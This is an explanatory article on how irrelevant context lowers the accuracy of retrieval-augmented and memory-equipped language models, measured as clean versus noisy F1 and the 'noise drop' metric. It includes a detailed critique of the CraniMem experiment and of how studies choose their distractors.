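# Measuring how irrelevant context degrades retrieval-augmented language models: clean and noisy F1 scores and the noise-drop metric

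## What do clean and noisy F1 scores measure?

Clean and noisy F1 scores come from running the same question-answering test on a language model system under two conditions. In the clean condition, the system receives only text relevant to the questions. In the noisy condition, the text also includes distractors, which do not help answer the questions. F1 is a number between 0 and 1 (many papers multiply it by 100) that measures how closely the system's answers match the reference answers, word by word. Researchers treat the gap between the two scores as the damage done by the irrelevant text. *CraniMem* (Mody, Panchal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a memory system for language model agents, measures this gap as clean F1 minus noisy F1 and calls it "noise drop".

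Tests of this kind exist because, in practice, a language model's input seldom contains only the text needed for the task. Two common designs, retrieval-augmented generation and agent memory, routinely add extra text to that input.

### How irrelevant text reaches the model

A language model can draw on what it learned in training and on its context, the text it is given when it answers. What it learned is incomplete and can go out of date, so retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds text to the context from an outside collection, such as Wikipedia or a company's help pages. Engineers first split the collection into short passages. For each question, a search program called the retriever ranks the passages by how well they match the question, based on either shared words or numerical representations of meaning. The system then copies the top-ranked passages into the prompt with the question,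 and the model writes its answer. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, split Wikipedia into 20 million passages and gave their models between 5 and 100 of them per question.

Retrievers rank passages by how closely they resemble the question, and a passage can resemble a question closely without containing the answer. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the example of a question about the winner of the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, for which a search also returns reports on the 2021 prize. If the system always fetches ten passages and only two contain the answer, it fills the other eight places with passages that don't. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, point to two further problems. The collection may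 already contain duplicates and outdated material, and the final step, which splits, merges and orders the passages into one prompt, can bury the useful one in the middle.

Such text can lower a model's accuracy as well as take up room in the prompt. In a small experiment by Dai and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, matched the reference answer on 23.6% of 500 questions when given no passages, but on only 8.0% when the prompt was full of unhelpful ones. The experiment used one small, old model, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems, but the result shows why researchers do not treat unhelpful text as neutral.

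Agent memory addresses a different shortage, the limited space in a model's context window, which is the text it can take in at once. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, often over hundreds of turns, and the record of its work soon outgrows that window. A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), describes the usual remedy as a loop of writing, managing and reading. The system saves items from the interaction, such as a user's preference or a deadline, in a store outside the window. It merges, updates or deletes entries as the store grows. When an entry is relevant to a later turn, the system searches the store and copies the best matches back into the prompt. Anthropic's guide for software engineers, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, gives the example of a Claude agent playing Pokémon that keeps notes on its maps and training progress, then reads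 them after its context resets so it can continue.

*Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) distinguishes RAG, which supplies facts from an outside collection, from memory, which holds material that belongs to one user or session and changes with it. Reading from memory is a search, so it has the same weakness as the retriever. Writing to memory adds another weakness, because the write stream, the sequence of items offered to the store, may include greetings, digressions and abandoned plans along with the facts that matter. An irrelevant item stored at turn 10 can still be retrieved into the prompt at turn 500.

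### What "context pollution" refers to

Several papers in this area call their subject "context pollution", but they do not all mean the same thing. Anthropic uses the term broadly, for irrelevant text that crowds the context window. In its guide, it compares a model's capacity to an "attention budget" that every added token (a word or piece of a word) draws on, and it expects context windows of all sizes to be affected by context pollution for the foreseeable future. Mody and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for snippets unrelated to the agent's current goal that the experimenters put into the write stream along with the task's own records.

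*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's own earlier output can degrade its later replies. In one conversation from the paper, a user asked for code using a method called UMAP, then three turns later told the model to use another method, t-SNE, instead. The model carried over a setting from its UMAP code, which introduced a bug. With its earlier reply removed from the context, the model wrote the t-SNE code correctly.

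A clean condition is hard to build for this sort of pollution because the messages containing the model's mistakes also contain information it needs. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested deleting everything the model had previously written. This works well when the user's messages contain the whole task. But on tau2-bench, a benchmark where models act through software tools, every tested model scored 0% because the deleted messages held the only record of what the tools had returned.

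The third meaning of "noise" is false text. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on defending RAG against misinformation, makes small, neutrally worded edits to retrieved passages so that they mislead. It then compares clean, mixed and polluted sets of equal size. A system that fails this test has used false information, which is a different fault from being distracted by irrelevant passages, and fixing one may not help with the other. In what follows, "noise" means irrelevant text, which neither helps answer the question nor contradicts the right answer.

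### Precision, recall, F1 and exact match

The scoring rules come from reading-comprehension tests, in particular from *SQuAD* (2016), a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The scorer strips punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" from both the system's answer and the reference answer. It then treats each as a bag of words, ignoring their order, and counts the words they share. Precision is the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the system's answer. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

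F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a system cannot get a high F1 by writing a whole paragraph that contains the answer. Exact match is stricter, giving 1 if the two strings are identical after the clean-up and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the reference answer is "Shirley Temple" and the system replies "The actress was Shirley Temple Black". Without the article the reply has five words, of which two are in the reference, so precision is 2/5, or 0.4. Both words of the reference are in the reply, so recall is 1. F1 is 0.8 divided by 1.4, which is 0.57. Other replies to the same question fare like this:

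| Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirley Temple | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temple | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| The actress was Shirley Temple Black | 0.4 | 1 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Shirley Jones | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the wrong answer "Shirley Jones" scores only 0.07 less than a full sentence naming the right person. Token F1 measures word overlap, which is an imperfect proxy for correctness. This matters when comparing clean and noisy scores because a noisy prompt may make a model wordier as well as more often wrong, and either change lowers F1.

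On SQuAD's test questions, even human answers scored only 77.0 on exact match, compared with 86.8 on F1, mostly because two people included different amounts of the same phrase ("monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough") rather than because they disagreed.

The F1 of a whole test is the mean of the F1 scores of its questions. If a question has several acceptable references, the scorer uses the one that gives the highest F1. For example, the Shirley Temple reply above has an F1 of 0.57. If a second question has the reference "Fort Richardson, California" and the reply "Fort Richardson", its precision is 1, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.8. The F1 of this two-question test is the mean of 0.57 and 0.8, about 0.69. Averaging the precisions and recalls first, then putting those averages into the formula, would give 0.76. A published F1 can therefore be correct even if it looks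 too low for the precision and recall printed next to it.

Some studies score answers differently. Chen and colleagues also call their method exact matching, but they count an answer as correct if the reference appears anywhere inside it, so "The actress was Shirley Temple Black" gets full marks. Cao and colleagues consider string matching too rigid to be reliable on its own. For short-answer questions, they first check whether the reply contains the reference. If it doesn't, three language models vote on whether the reply means the same thing. Because of these differences, a ten-point drop in one study may not be equivalent to a ten-point drop in another.

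### HotpotQA

Several noise experiments, including the one by Mody and colleagues, take their questions from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). Crowd workers wrote its 112,779 questions, usually after seeing two Wikipedia paragraphs and being asked for a question that needs both. One question asks for the former band of a member of Mother Love Bone who died just before the album "Apple" came out. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies him as the singer Andrew Wood, but only the paragraph on the album "Return to Olympus" connects him with the answer, Malfunkshun.

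Questions like this suit noise testing because the system must find two pieces of evidence among the distractors, and if it misses either one, it usually gets the answer wrong. The crowd workers also marked the sentences that support each answer, so an experimenter knows which text is evidence.

HotpotQA includes a noisy condition, the distractor setting, in which the system receives the two paragraphs the question was based on, shuffled with eight others that a word-matching search returned for the question. Yang and colleagues' baseline system scored an F1 of 63.58 with the two right paragraphs alone and 58.28 with the eight distractors added, a gap of 5.3 points that would later be called a noise drop. In a harder setting, the system had to find the right paragraphs among more than five million, and F1 fell to 34.36. This larger drop reflects missing paragraphs as well as irrelevant ones,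 because the search often failed to return the right paragraphs.

Yang and colleagues checked 100 HotpotQA questions by hand and found that about 6% needed only one paragraph and 2% had no answer. A newer concern is that language models may answer correctly without any passage, because they train on web text that includes Wikipedia, and HotpotQA was built from an October 2017 Wikipedia snapshot. Chen and colleagues instead wrote questions from the latest news to keep the model's stored knowledge from affecting the results.

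### Where paired testing came from

Researchers were scoring systems with and without distracting text before today's chatbots existed. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) ended SQuAD paragraphs with an added sentence that resembled an answer to the question but did not answer it. In one paragraph, John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The added sentence is about a made-up quarterback, Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a strong model of the time answered Elway without the added sentence and Dean with it. Across sixteen models, the added sentences lowered average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4.

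That is close to a worst case, because Jia and Liang tried several candidate sentences on each model and kept whichever produced the worst answer. When they picked the sentence at random, the sixteen scores averaged 46.6, which is still a large drop. They also tested people on the altered paragraphs, a control that later studies often skip. Human F1 fell by only 3.4 points with the random sentence, which is good evidence that the questions were still fair.

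Six years later, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to large language models and school arithmetic. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the model must find Jessica's age. The answer is 24, with or without an added sentence about the age of Claire's father 20 years ago. An OpenAI model, shown a worked example with its reasoning written out, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the versions with an irrelevant sentence. The first figure is high partly because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. This selection helps the comparison, because most failures in the noisy condition are then on problems the model can otherwise solve. They also divided noisy accuracy by clean accuracy, an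 early way of expressing the gap in relative terms.

Chen and colleagues brought paired testing to RAG. Their distractors were real web search passages that were on the question's topic but did not contain the answer, and they raised the share of distractors in steps. ChatGPT's accuracy on the English questions fell from 96.33% with no distractors to 76.00% when distractors made up 80% of the passages. Most of the drop came after the 60% level, where accuracy was still 90.00%.

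All of these figures describe models the field has long since replaced. Cao and colleagues tested eleven later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with noise that came only from the mistakes of an ordinary search. Every model scored above 75% on each of three measures of robustness, one of which is how often a model answers at least as well with retrieved passages as without them.

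## Where does the noise-drop metric come from, and what did its first experiment find?

Mody and four colleagues at the Dwarkadas Jivanlal Sanghvi College of Engineering coined the name "noise drop" in their March 2026 paper on CraniMem, a memory system. The paper is mainly about the system, and the metric takes up one line of an appendix. ICLR (2026), a machine learning conference, lists the five in its 27 April workshop on memory for language model agents.

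Mody and colleagues argue that many agent memories work like a database with improvised rules for reading and writing, so noise can crowd out important events. Their alternative borrows two ideas from neuroscience. The brain suppresses unimportant input before it reaches memory, and it later replays selected experiences to move them from a fast store to a slower, more durable one. These analogies motivated the design, but the experiment only tests how well the finished system answers questions.

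### How CraniMem decides what to remember

Each incoming message first goes through a relevance gate. An embedding model converts the message and a description of the agent's current goal into two lists of numbers that represent their meaning. CraniMem then computes the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. If the similarity is below a set threshold, CraniMem discards the message.

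The paper's appendix states this rule, but the prompts printed a few pages later are less strict. With one prompt, a language model classifies each low-similarity message as a command, a change of goal, relevant context or noise, so an abrupt but important instruction can still be recognized. With another, the model treats each high-similarity message as already relevant and only assigns utility scores. No step checks whether a message that resembles the goal is useful.

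The language model then rates the message from 0 to 1 for importance, surprise and emotion, and CraniMem takes the mean of the three as the message's utility. For example, if the agent's goal is to manage a project and the user writes "Project X is due Friday", ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 would give a utility of 0.5.

The message then enters a buffer that holds the most recent turns and drops the oldest when it is full. Every so many turns, or when the agent is idle, CraniMem goes through the buffer and scores each item for long-term storage:

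replay score = utility × (1 + α × frequency bonus)

The bonus grows when the names in the item keep recurring or the agent keeps returning to it, and α sets how much the bonus counts. With α at 0.5 and a bonus of 1, the deadline's score rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the threshold for long-term storage were 0.7, the deadline would pass only because it had come up repeatedly. CraniMem discards low-utility items to keep the memory small.

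Long-term storage is a knowledge graph, a network of named things joined by labelled relations. For example, "Project X" is linked to "Friday" by the relation "due on". A language model extracts the things and relations from the text, and the system merges repeated facts. Following links between facts should help with questions that need two pieces of evidence. The extraction prompt includes an instruction to skip any sentence without a named entity. Taken literally, this would exclude "I am allergic to peanuts", which is an example of high-priority information in the gating prompt.

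To answer a question, CraniMem searches both the buffer and the graph and merges the results into one block of context. The final prompt calls for only the answer, such as a name or a date, with no full sentences. This affects the scores below because token F1 penalizes extra words.

### The clean and noisy runs

For the noisy condition, Mody and colleagues inject snippets unrelated to the agent's goal into the write stream, m at a time, on a fixed schedule. Each system applies the same writing rules to these snippets as to the real items. A system that stores everything will have the snippets in its memory when it searches, whereas CraniMem can reject them at the gate.

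Mody and colleagues interpret a lower noise drop (clean F1 minus noisy F1) as a sign of higher robustness and of "better memory gating and retrieval precision under distraction". The noise drop alone can't support the second interpretation, because both F1 scores measure the system's output. The drop would be just as small if the gate admitted every distractor but the distractors didn't affect the model's answers.

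The drop can also be negative. In *PERMA* (2026), which tests how well memory systems track a user's preferences, the systems scored better in the noisy setting than in the clean one. If a lower drop is always better, such a system would rank above one whose answers did not change, which is odd for a measure of robustness.

Mody and colleagues ran the test on 100 questions sampled from the HotpotQA validation set. The abstract refers to "long horizon benchmarks", but the results cover only HotpotQA, whose questions are independent of one another. The paper does not state whether the memory starts empty for each question. If it carried over, paragraphs stored for earlier questions would have acted as distractors even in the clean condition.

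### Results on 100 questions

The main comparison uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, with three memory systems. The simplest is plain RAG, which the paper calls "Vanilla RAG". Another is Mem0, an existing system designed for production use.

| System | Clean precision | Clean recall | Clean F1 | Noisy precision | Noisy recall | Noisy F1 | Noise drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
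| Plain RAG | 0.092 | 0.366 | 0.095 | 0.058 | 0.339 | 0.068 | 0.027 |
| Mem0 | 0.234 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.205 | 0.281 | 0.198 | 0.036 |
| CraniMem | 0.329 | 0.325 | 0.323 | 0.315 | 0.317 | 0.312 | 0.011 |

CraniMem has the highest F1 in both conditions and the smallest drop. Mem0 has the largest drop, although its noisy F1 is nearly three times that of plain RAG. As a fraction of the clean score, plain RAG's drop is the largest. With only 100 questions, a drop of 0.011 is about the same as one answer going from fully correct to wrong.

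All of these scores are low, even without noise. With only relevant material in its write stream, CraniMem scored about half as high as Yang and colleagues' 2018 baseline did with only the two relevant paragraphs. The comparison is loose, since Yang and colleagues trained their system on HotpotQA and tested it on far more questions. Still, injected noise accounts for only a small part of the gap between CraniMem's score and a perfect one.

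Mody and colleagues then compared CraniMem with plain RAG on three more open models of similar size. The table below repeats Qwen2.5-7B to show its latency, the average time per turn including memory reads and writes.

| Model | System | Clean F1 | Noisy F1 | Noise drop | Clean latency (s) | Noisy latency (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain RAG | 0.095 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 68.1 | 59.0 |
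| Qwen2.5-7B | CraniMem | 0.323 | 0.312 | 0.011 | 54.0 | 112.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Plain RAG | 0.175 | 0.096 | 0.079 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CraniMem | 0.284 | 0.280 | 0.004 | 9.0 | 252.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Plain RAG | 0.276 | 0.116 | 0.160 | 44.4 | 61.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CraniMem | 0.338 | 0.323 | 0.015 | 70.2 | 134.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Plain RAG | 0.247 | 0.118 | 0.129 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Mistral-7B | CraniMem | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.022 | 13.9 | 381.2 |

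The Gemma result is the most persuasive. Plain RAG had a clean F1 of 0.276, not far behind CraniMem, but lost more than half of it when noise was added, while CraniMem lost 0.015. The pattern is much the same on Mistral. On their workshop poster, Mody and colleagues describe CraniMem's drops of 0.004 to 0.022 as "near-zero". But they tested Mem0 only on Qwen2.5-7B, so the evidence that CraniMem is more robust than another purpose-built memory system comes from a single model.

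Under noise, CraniMem took about twice as long per turn as plain RAG on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma, 37 times as long on Qwen2.5-Coder and 69 times as long on Mistral. On Qwen2.5-7B, Mem0 took 10.4 seconds and CraniMem took 112.4. Mody and colleagues attribute the extra latency to consolidation and the knowledge graph, but CraniMem also runs both in the clean condition, where Mistral needed only 14 seconds per turn. The rise to 381 seconds probably comes from handling the distractors, since each one needs an embedding and may need a language model call before the gate can reject it. Noise therefore affected CraniMem considerably, in a way that F1 does not measure. The timings are hard to interpret beyond that, because plain RAG took 68 seconds per turn on one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 4 seconds on another of the same size, a difference the paper does not explain.

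### What the precision and recall scores add

On Qwen2.5-7B, plain RAG had higher recall than CraniMem in both conditions, but less than a third of CraniMem's F1. The paper calls its scores "standard classification and retrieval quality measures" but doesn't say what they count. If they count words shared with the reference answer, as is usual for HotpotQA, plain RAG's replies contained at least as much of the right answers as CraniMem's did, but also many more unnecessary words.

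Much of CraniMem's lead on this model may therefore come from shorter answers. Mody and colleagues kept the model and its decoding settings fixed, and they refer to the same set of published prompts for all their evaluations. If plain RAG was told to give only the bare answer, Qwen2.5-7B mostly failed to follow that instruction. If plain RAG wasn't given the instruction, the comparison mixes the effect of the memory with the effect of the prompt. The other three models don't show such a large gap between precision and recall. With Gemma, for example, plain RAG's clean precision was 0.303 and its recall 0.268, so its large drop is harder to attribute to long answers.

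Under noise, Mem0's recall rose from 0.262 to 0.281, meaning its replies contained slightly more of the reference answers on average, but its precision fell. Its F1 drop of 0.036, the largest of the three on this model, therefore comes from extra or wrong words in the replies.

The F1 scores in the table do not match the precision and recall beside them. For plain RAG under noise, the harmonic mean of 0.058 and 0.339 is 0.099, but the published F1 is 0.068. Computing F1 for each question and then averaging would explain the mismatch, since the result is never higher than the F1 computed from average precision and average recall. All eighteen distinct F1 scores in the paper are lower than the harmonic mean of their reported precision and recall.

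The two methods rank the systems differently, though. Calculated from the averaged precision and recall, the noise drops on Qwen2.5-7B would be 0.048 for plain RAG, 0.010 for Mem0 and 0.011 for CraniMem. Mem0 would go from the largest drop to nearly tied with CraniMem for the smallest, so the ranking is fragile. Per-question averaging is still the better choice because it matches how other HotpotQA results are calculated.

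### Why the test suits the gate

The experiment is hard to repeat because the paper omits many details. The paper doesn't give the number of distractors per injection (m), the injection schedule, the source of the distractors, or an example of one. It also leaves out the gate's threshold, the buffer size, and the number of passages plain RAG retrieved. Without m, a reader can't tell whether CraniMem was tested against a few irrelevant sentences or many.

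The repository Rklearns/CraniMEM, which Mody and colleagues offer as the implementation, lists files for the gate, the buffer, the graph and the prompts, but none for running the evaluation or injecting noise. The user sets the thresholds and memory limits. Someone could install and use CraniMem from this repository, but to measure noise drop they would have to design the noisy condition themselves.

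Song and Xin (2026) specify their noise in more detail in *D-MEM*, which describes another gated memory from the same month and tests it on long conversations. A language model wrote the distractors, of which 40% were conversational filler ("Yeah doing well!"), 30% were status updates ("brb getting coffee") and 30% were tangents ("Did you see the game?"). Song and Xin inserted these at random positions until they made up 75% of all turns. This description is still ambiguous, because the paper also defines the noise ratio relative to the length of the original conversation, and under that definition a ratio of 0.75 would make only 43% of the turns noise.

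A bigger problem than the missing numbers is that the test uses the kind of noise CraniMem's gate was designed to catch. The gate looks for messages that are dissimilar to the goal, and the injected snippets are unrelated to the goal. One of CraniMem's prompts lists "off-topic distractions" as an example of noise. The test shows that the gate catches such text, but it provides little evidence about distractors that share the goal's topic, which are the ones a search is most likely to return.

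Off-topic noise can be hard for the baseline. *MINTEval* (2026), a study of agent memory, inserted one, three or five distracting sentences between the facts of simple artificial stories. Sentences from novels, which looked nothing like the facts, hurt plain RAG more than sentences written in the same style as the facts, because the retriever selected them more often. The type of noise made little difference to the other two systems tested, a purpose-built memory and a model that read the full text. If the same held for HotpotQA, Mody and colleagues' choice of noise would have been hard for plain RAG and easy for CraniMem, which would widen the gap between them.

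Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested nearly the opposite kind of noise. The agent did household tasks in a text-based simulation and saved a summary of each attempt. In the noisy condition, Reddy followed every real summary with three fake ones that had the same task description but recorded a failed attempt. With a memory that kept everything, the agent retrieved items very similar to the current task, but the share of retrieved items that were useful fell from 20.2% to 12.4%. CraniMem's gate would probably have let these distractors through, because they match the goal as closely as the real items.

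Reddy's own system, which discards failed and redundant items first, fell only from 16.9% to 16.6% on the same measure. But this noise also suits the filter, and Reddy calls the test "a regime constructed to favor the method". Song and Xin's experiment similarly favors their gate, which automatically assigns zero usefulness to filler and momentary status updates, which together make up 70% of the noise. Designers of memory filters seem to test them mostly on the kinds of noise the filters were built to remove.

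Even if the noise were neutral, the results could not show that the gate was responsible, because CraniMem also differs from plain RAG in its utility scores, buffer, knowledge graph and search method. Mody and colleagues write that the results indicate "goal directed gating prevents distractors from entering memory", but they did not run CraniMem with the gate switched off or report how many distractors the gate rejected. The knowledge graph alone might account for much of the difference, since the extraction prompt includes an instruction to skip general statements. Mody and colleagues also claim in their introduction that selective forgetting with "temporal decay" beats both unlimited retention and aggressive compression, but neither results table includes a compression baseline, and none of the published formulas has a decay term.

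The missing comparison is not difficult to run. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, tested one store with and without a gate. They offered the store 10 correct facts and 40 distractors that closely resembled the test questions. Without the gate, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 13.3% of the questions correctly. With the gate, the store admitted only 12 to 14 of the 50 items, and accuracy rose to 100%. Only the gate changed, so it must have caused the improvement.

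Zahn and Chana's noise also favors their gate, which relies mainly on the reputation of the source. All the correct facts came from reputable sources and all the distractors from disreputable ones. Some of the distractors were outdated or unverified claims, so the test covers false text as well as irrelevant text. In a second experiment with Wikipedia data, they checked how much the gate depended on source information. Accuracy was 85.2% without the gate, 98.1% with it, and 96.4% when the gate had no information about the source. That last result is better evidence for gating than the jump from 13.3% to 100%, because the gate could not use the source's reputation.

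A gate can also discard evidence by mistake, and noise drop detects this poorly. If the gate rejects the same evidence in both the clean and noisy conditions, both F1 scores fall and the loss cancels out in the subtraction. A very strict gate could have a noise drop near zero because it lets in almost nothing.

Mody and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They used 100 questions because of limited computing resources and write that this "limits the statistical strength of the reported numbers". They name latency as the main practical drawback and plan to leave for future work larger tests, ablations (runs with one component removed) and more systematic comparisons with Mem0 and other memory systems. In their repository, they add that performance depends on the quality of the gating and utility scores. They do not discuss the match between the noise and the gate.

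### Whether the name caught on

The calculation behind noise drop predates the name. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey published ten months before the CraniMem paper, lists "Accuracy Drop / F1 Drop / Metric Drop" as standard measures. It defines them as the difference, absolute or as a percentage, between a score on ordinary test data and the same score on harder data. Mody and colleagues use the absolute F1 drop and make the data harder by injecting distractors.

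No later paper seems to have adopted "noise drop" as a metric name, although several have made the same kind of comparison. Reddy reports clean and noisy scores without naming the difference between them. *Rosetta Memory* (2026), on a memory that different language models can share, comes closest to the CraniMem set-up. It reports token F1 with zero to three noisy entries added to the memory, so readers can see how F1 changes as noise increases, but the noise includes outdated and contradictory facts as well as irrelevant ones.

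*MeMo* (2026) uses the symbol Δ for the change in accuracy relative to a run with no distractors. Its system trains a second model to hold the contents of a document collection instead of searching the documents. Adding one distractor document per evidence document lowered the accuracy of two conventional retrieval systems by up to 6.22 points. MeMo's accuracy rose 0.55 points on one benchmark and fell 1.77 on the other, both within the normal variation between runs.

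*DuMateBench* (2026) reports how many percentage points an agent loses when its workspace fills up with old backups, duplicates and conflicting or corrupted files. All five agents ran on the same model, Opus 4.8, but lost between 1.67 and 20.08 points. This supports the CraniMem experiment's assumption that the software around a model can largely determine how much noise hurts its performance.

*RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate apps and websites, uses a corresponding metric called "Degradation", which is a percentage of the clean score. A system that falls from 0.50 to 0.40 has a Degradation of 20% but a noise drop of 0.10. *DeepTumorVQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about CT scans, uses the phrase "noise drops" only to describe accuracy lost at a 10% noise level, which is unrelated to F1 or irrelevant text.

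## How is irrelevant context chosen and injected?

To build a noisy condition, researchers must decide what the distractors contain, where they enter the system, whether they displace other text, and how many there are. Mody and colleagues left most of these choices unstated, but each one can change the gap between clean and noisy scores by several points, even when the system under test stays the same.

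### What the distractors contain

The simplest noise is meaningless text. In *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) strung together random words from a model's vocabulary, producing lines like "history transform cover managed that hand black". Experimenters can also draw random passages from the collection, which read normally but are about another subject. For agent memory, the equivalent is unrelated chat, such as the small talk in Song and Xin's test. Hard distractors are more closely related to the question. Experimenters usually get them by running the search and keeping the top results that lack the answer, as Chen and colleagues did with web pages.

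Some studies also inject stale or conflicting facts, such as a user's old address or a wrong date. Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, treat these separately from irrelevant text because the system's task is different. It has to work out which of two facts is current, rather than find the same evidence among more text. If a user's preferences change, the right answer changes too, so a system can retrieve the old evidence correctly and still be wrong.

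The type of irrelevant passage matters. In *The Power of Noise* (2024), Florin Cuconasu and colleagues compared random passages with passages that were related to the question but didn't answer it. The random ones did no harm and sometimes helped, while the related ones made answers worse. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) studies the harmful kind more closely.

Wu and colleagues compared more types of noise in their benchmark, NoiserBench. They gave each model the evidence together with one type of noise, then asked a multiple-choice question whose four options were the right answer, two wrong answers and "Uncertain". The table shows average accuracy over seven question sets for the two small open models they report in most detail.

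| Added to the evidence | Llama3-8B (%) | Qwen2-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.57 | 86.46 |
| Random words | 89.89 | 88.11 |
| Off-topic passages | 88.73 | 86.60 |
| On-topic passages without the answer | 85.37 | 83.65 |
| False passages | 45.58 | 33.96 |

False text lowered scores by far the most. Both models scored lower with the evidence and false passages together than with no passages (51.58% and 43.01%). If a study mixes conflicting facts with irrelevant ones and reports a single gap, that gap will therefore mostly reflect the conflicting facts.

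Meaningless text raised accuracy, which is also surprising. Wu and colleagues call random words and off-topic passages "beneficial noise", and found that models given such noise reasoned more clearly, put their answers in a more standard format and were more confident in answers based on the evidence. The gains are small, and close to zero for off-topic passages on Qwen2-7B. Still, a test that uses only this kind of text could give a noise drop of zero or below for a system with no defence against distraction.

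Some of NoiserBench's seven noise types don't involve distractors. One adds spelling mistakes to the text, another inserts links and computer code, and another puts a false assumption in the question, such as asking who hosted the 1980 football World Cup, which never took place. Only the random words, the off-topic passages and the on-topic passages count as irrelevant text here.

On-topic passages lowered the two models' scores by only 1.20 and 2.81 points, which seems little for the type that Cuconasu and colleagues found harmful. The multiple-choice format may partly explain this. A distractor can mislead a model more easily if the wrong answer it suggests is one of the options, and Wu and colleagues built the wrong options to match their false passages, not their on-topic ones. With free-response questions, a model can copy whatever answer the distractor suggests.

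### Scoring how distracting a passage is

Sorting passages into "random" and "hard" hides large differences within each group. Amiraz and colleagues instead give every irrelevant passage a score between 0 and 1. They show a model the question and that one passage, and instruct it to answer from the passage or, if the passage doesn't contain the answer, to output "NO-RESPONSE". Since the passage is irrelevant, abstaining is always the correct reply. The score is the probability that the model does something else:

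distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

A passage's score is one minus the probability that the model would abstain, so a passage with an abstention probability of 0.9 scores 0.1. The calculation takes little compute because the probability is available once the model has processed the prompt, before it generates any text.

The score is meaningful only if the passage is irrelevant. Amiraz and colleagues therefore discard any passage that contains the reference answer and use a second model to discard passages that imply it. This check can still fail when a question has several right answers and the dataset lists only some of them. A helpful passage may then be kept as a distractor, and a model that uses it to give a correct but unlisted answer appears to have been distracted.

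A score can also be high because the model ignores the instruction and answers from what it learned in training, so it rarely abstains, whatever the passage contains. This would raise the scores of all passages for the same question alike, so Amiraz and colleagues treat the score mainly as a way to rank those passages.

They used the score to compare eight ways of finding or writing distractors. The plainest was to take the highest-ranked irrelevant passage from an ordinary search by meaning. Another added a reranker, a slower and more careful model that reorders the top 20 results. They also tried a search that aims for the question's topic while steering away from its answer. Such a search represents texts as lists of numbers, so this takes only a subtraction:

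search vector = question vector − λ × answer vector

Here λ sets how strongly the search avoids the answer, and a value of 1 worked best. This search also ran with and without the reranker. For the remaining four methods, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the passages:

- **Related topic:** for a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, the passage gives his son's.
- **Hypothetical:** the passage describes an imagined or different setting in which the answer would be different.
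- **Negation:** the passage mentions a wrong answer and denies it, for example as a common misconception.
- **Modal:** the passage offers a wrong answer as a mere possibility, with words like "may have been".

The ordinary search with a reranker produced the most distracting passage, alone or tied, for 52% of the questions, more than any other method. The related-topic passages written by Claude were the most distracting for only 12.4%. Experimenters often ask a language model to write their distractors, and this result suggests that topical but harmless text can be much easier to ignore than what the system's own search returns.

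Irrelevant passages near the top of the results also distracted models more than those further down, and the reranker raised the distraction scores of the top few. Amiraz and colleagues attribute this to selection. An irrelevant passage reaches the top only if the retriever wrongly scores it as relevant, and such a passage is also more likely to mislead the model that reads it. Sampling distractors from far down the results, or at random, therefore makes the test easier than real use.

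To check that the score predicts drops in accuracy, they put a distractor in the prompt next to a passage containing the answer. They called a distractor hard if it scored above 0.8 and weak if it scored below 0.2. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, seven open models answered between 78.5% and 84.1% of questions correctly when given only the passage with the answer. Adding one weak distractor lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and adding one hard distractor lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, lost 1.0 point with a weak distractor and 5.9 with a hard one. Both tests added a single passage, so the number of distractors alone is a poor measure of a test's difficulty.

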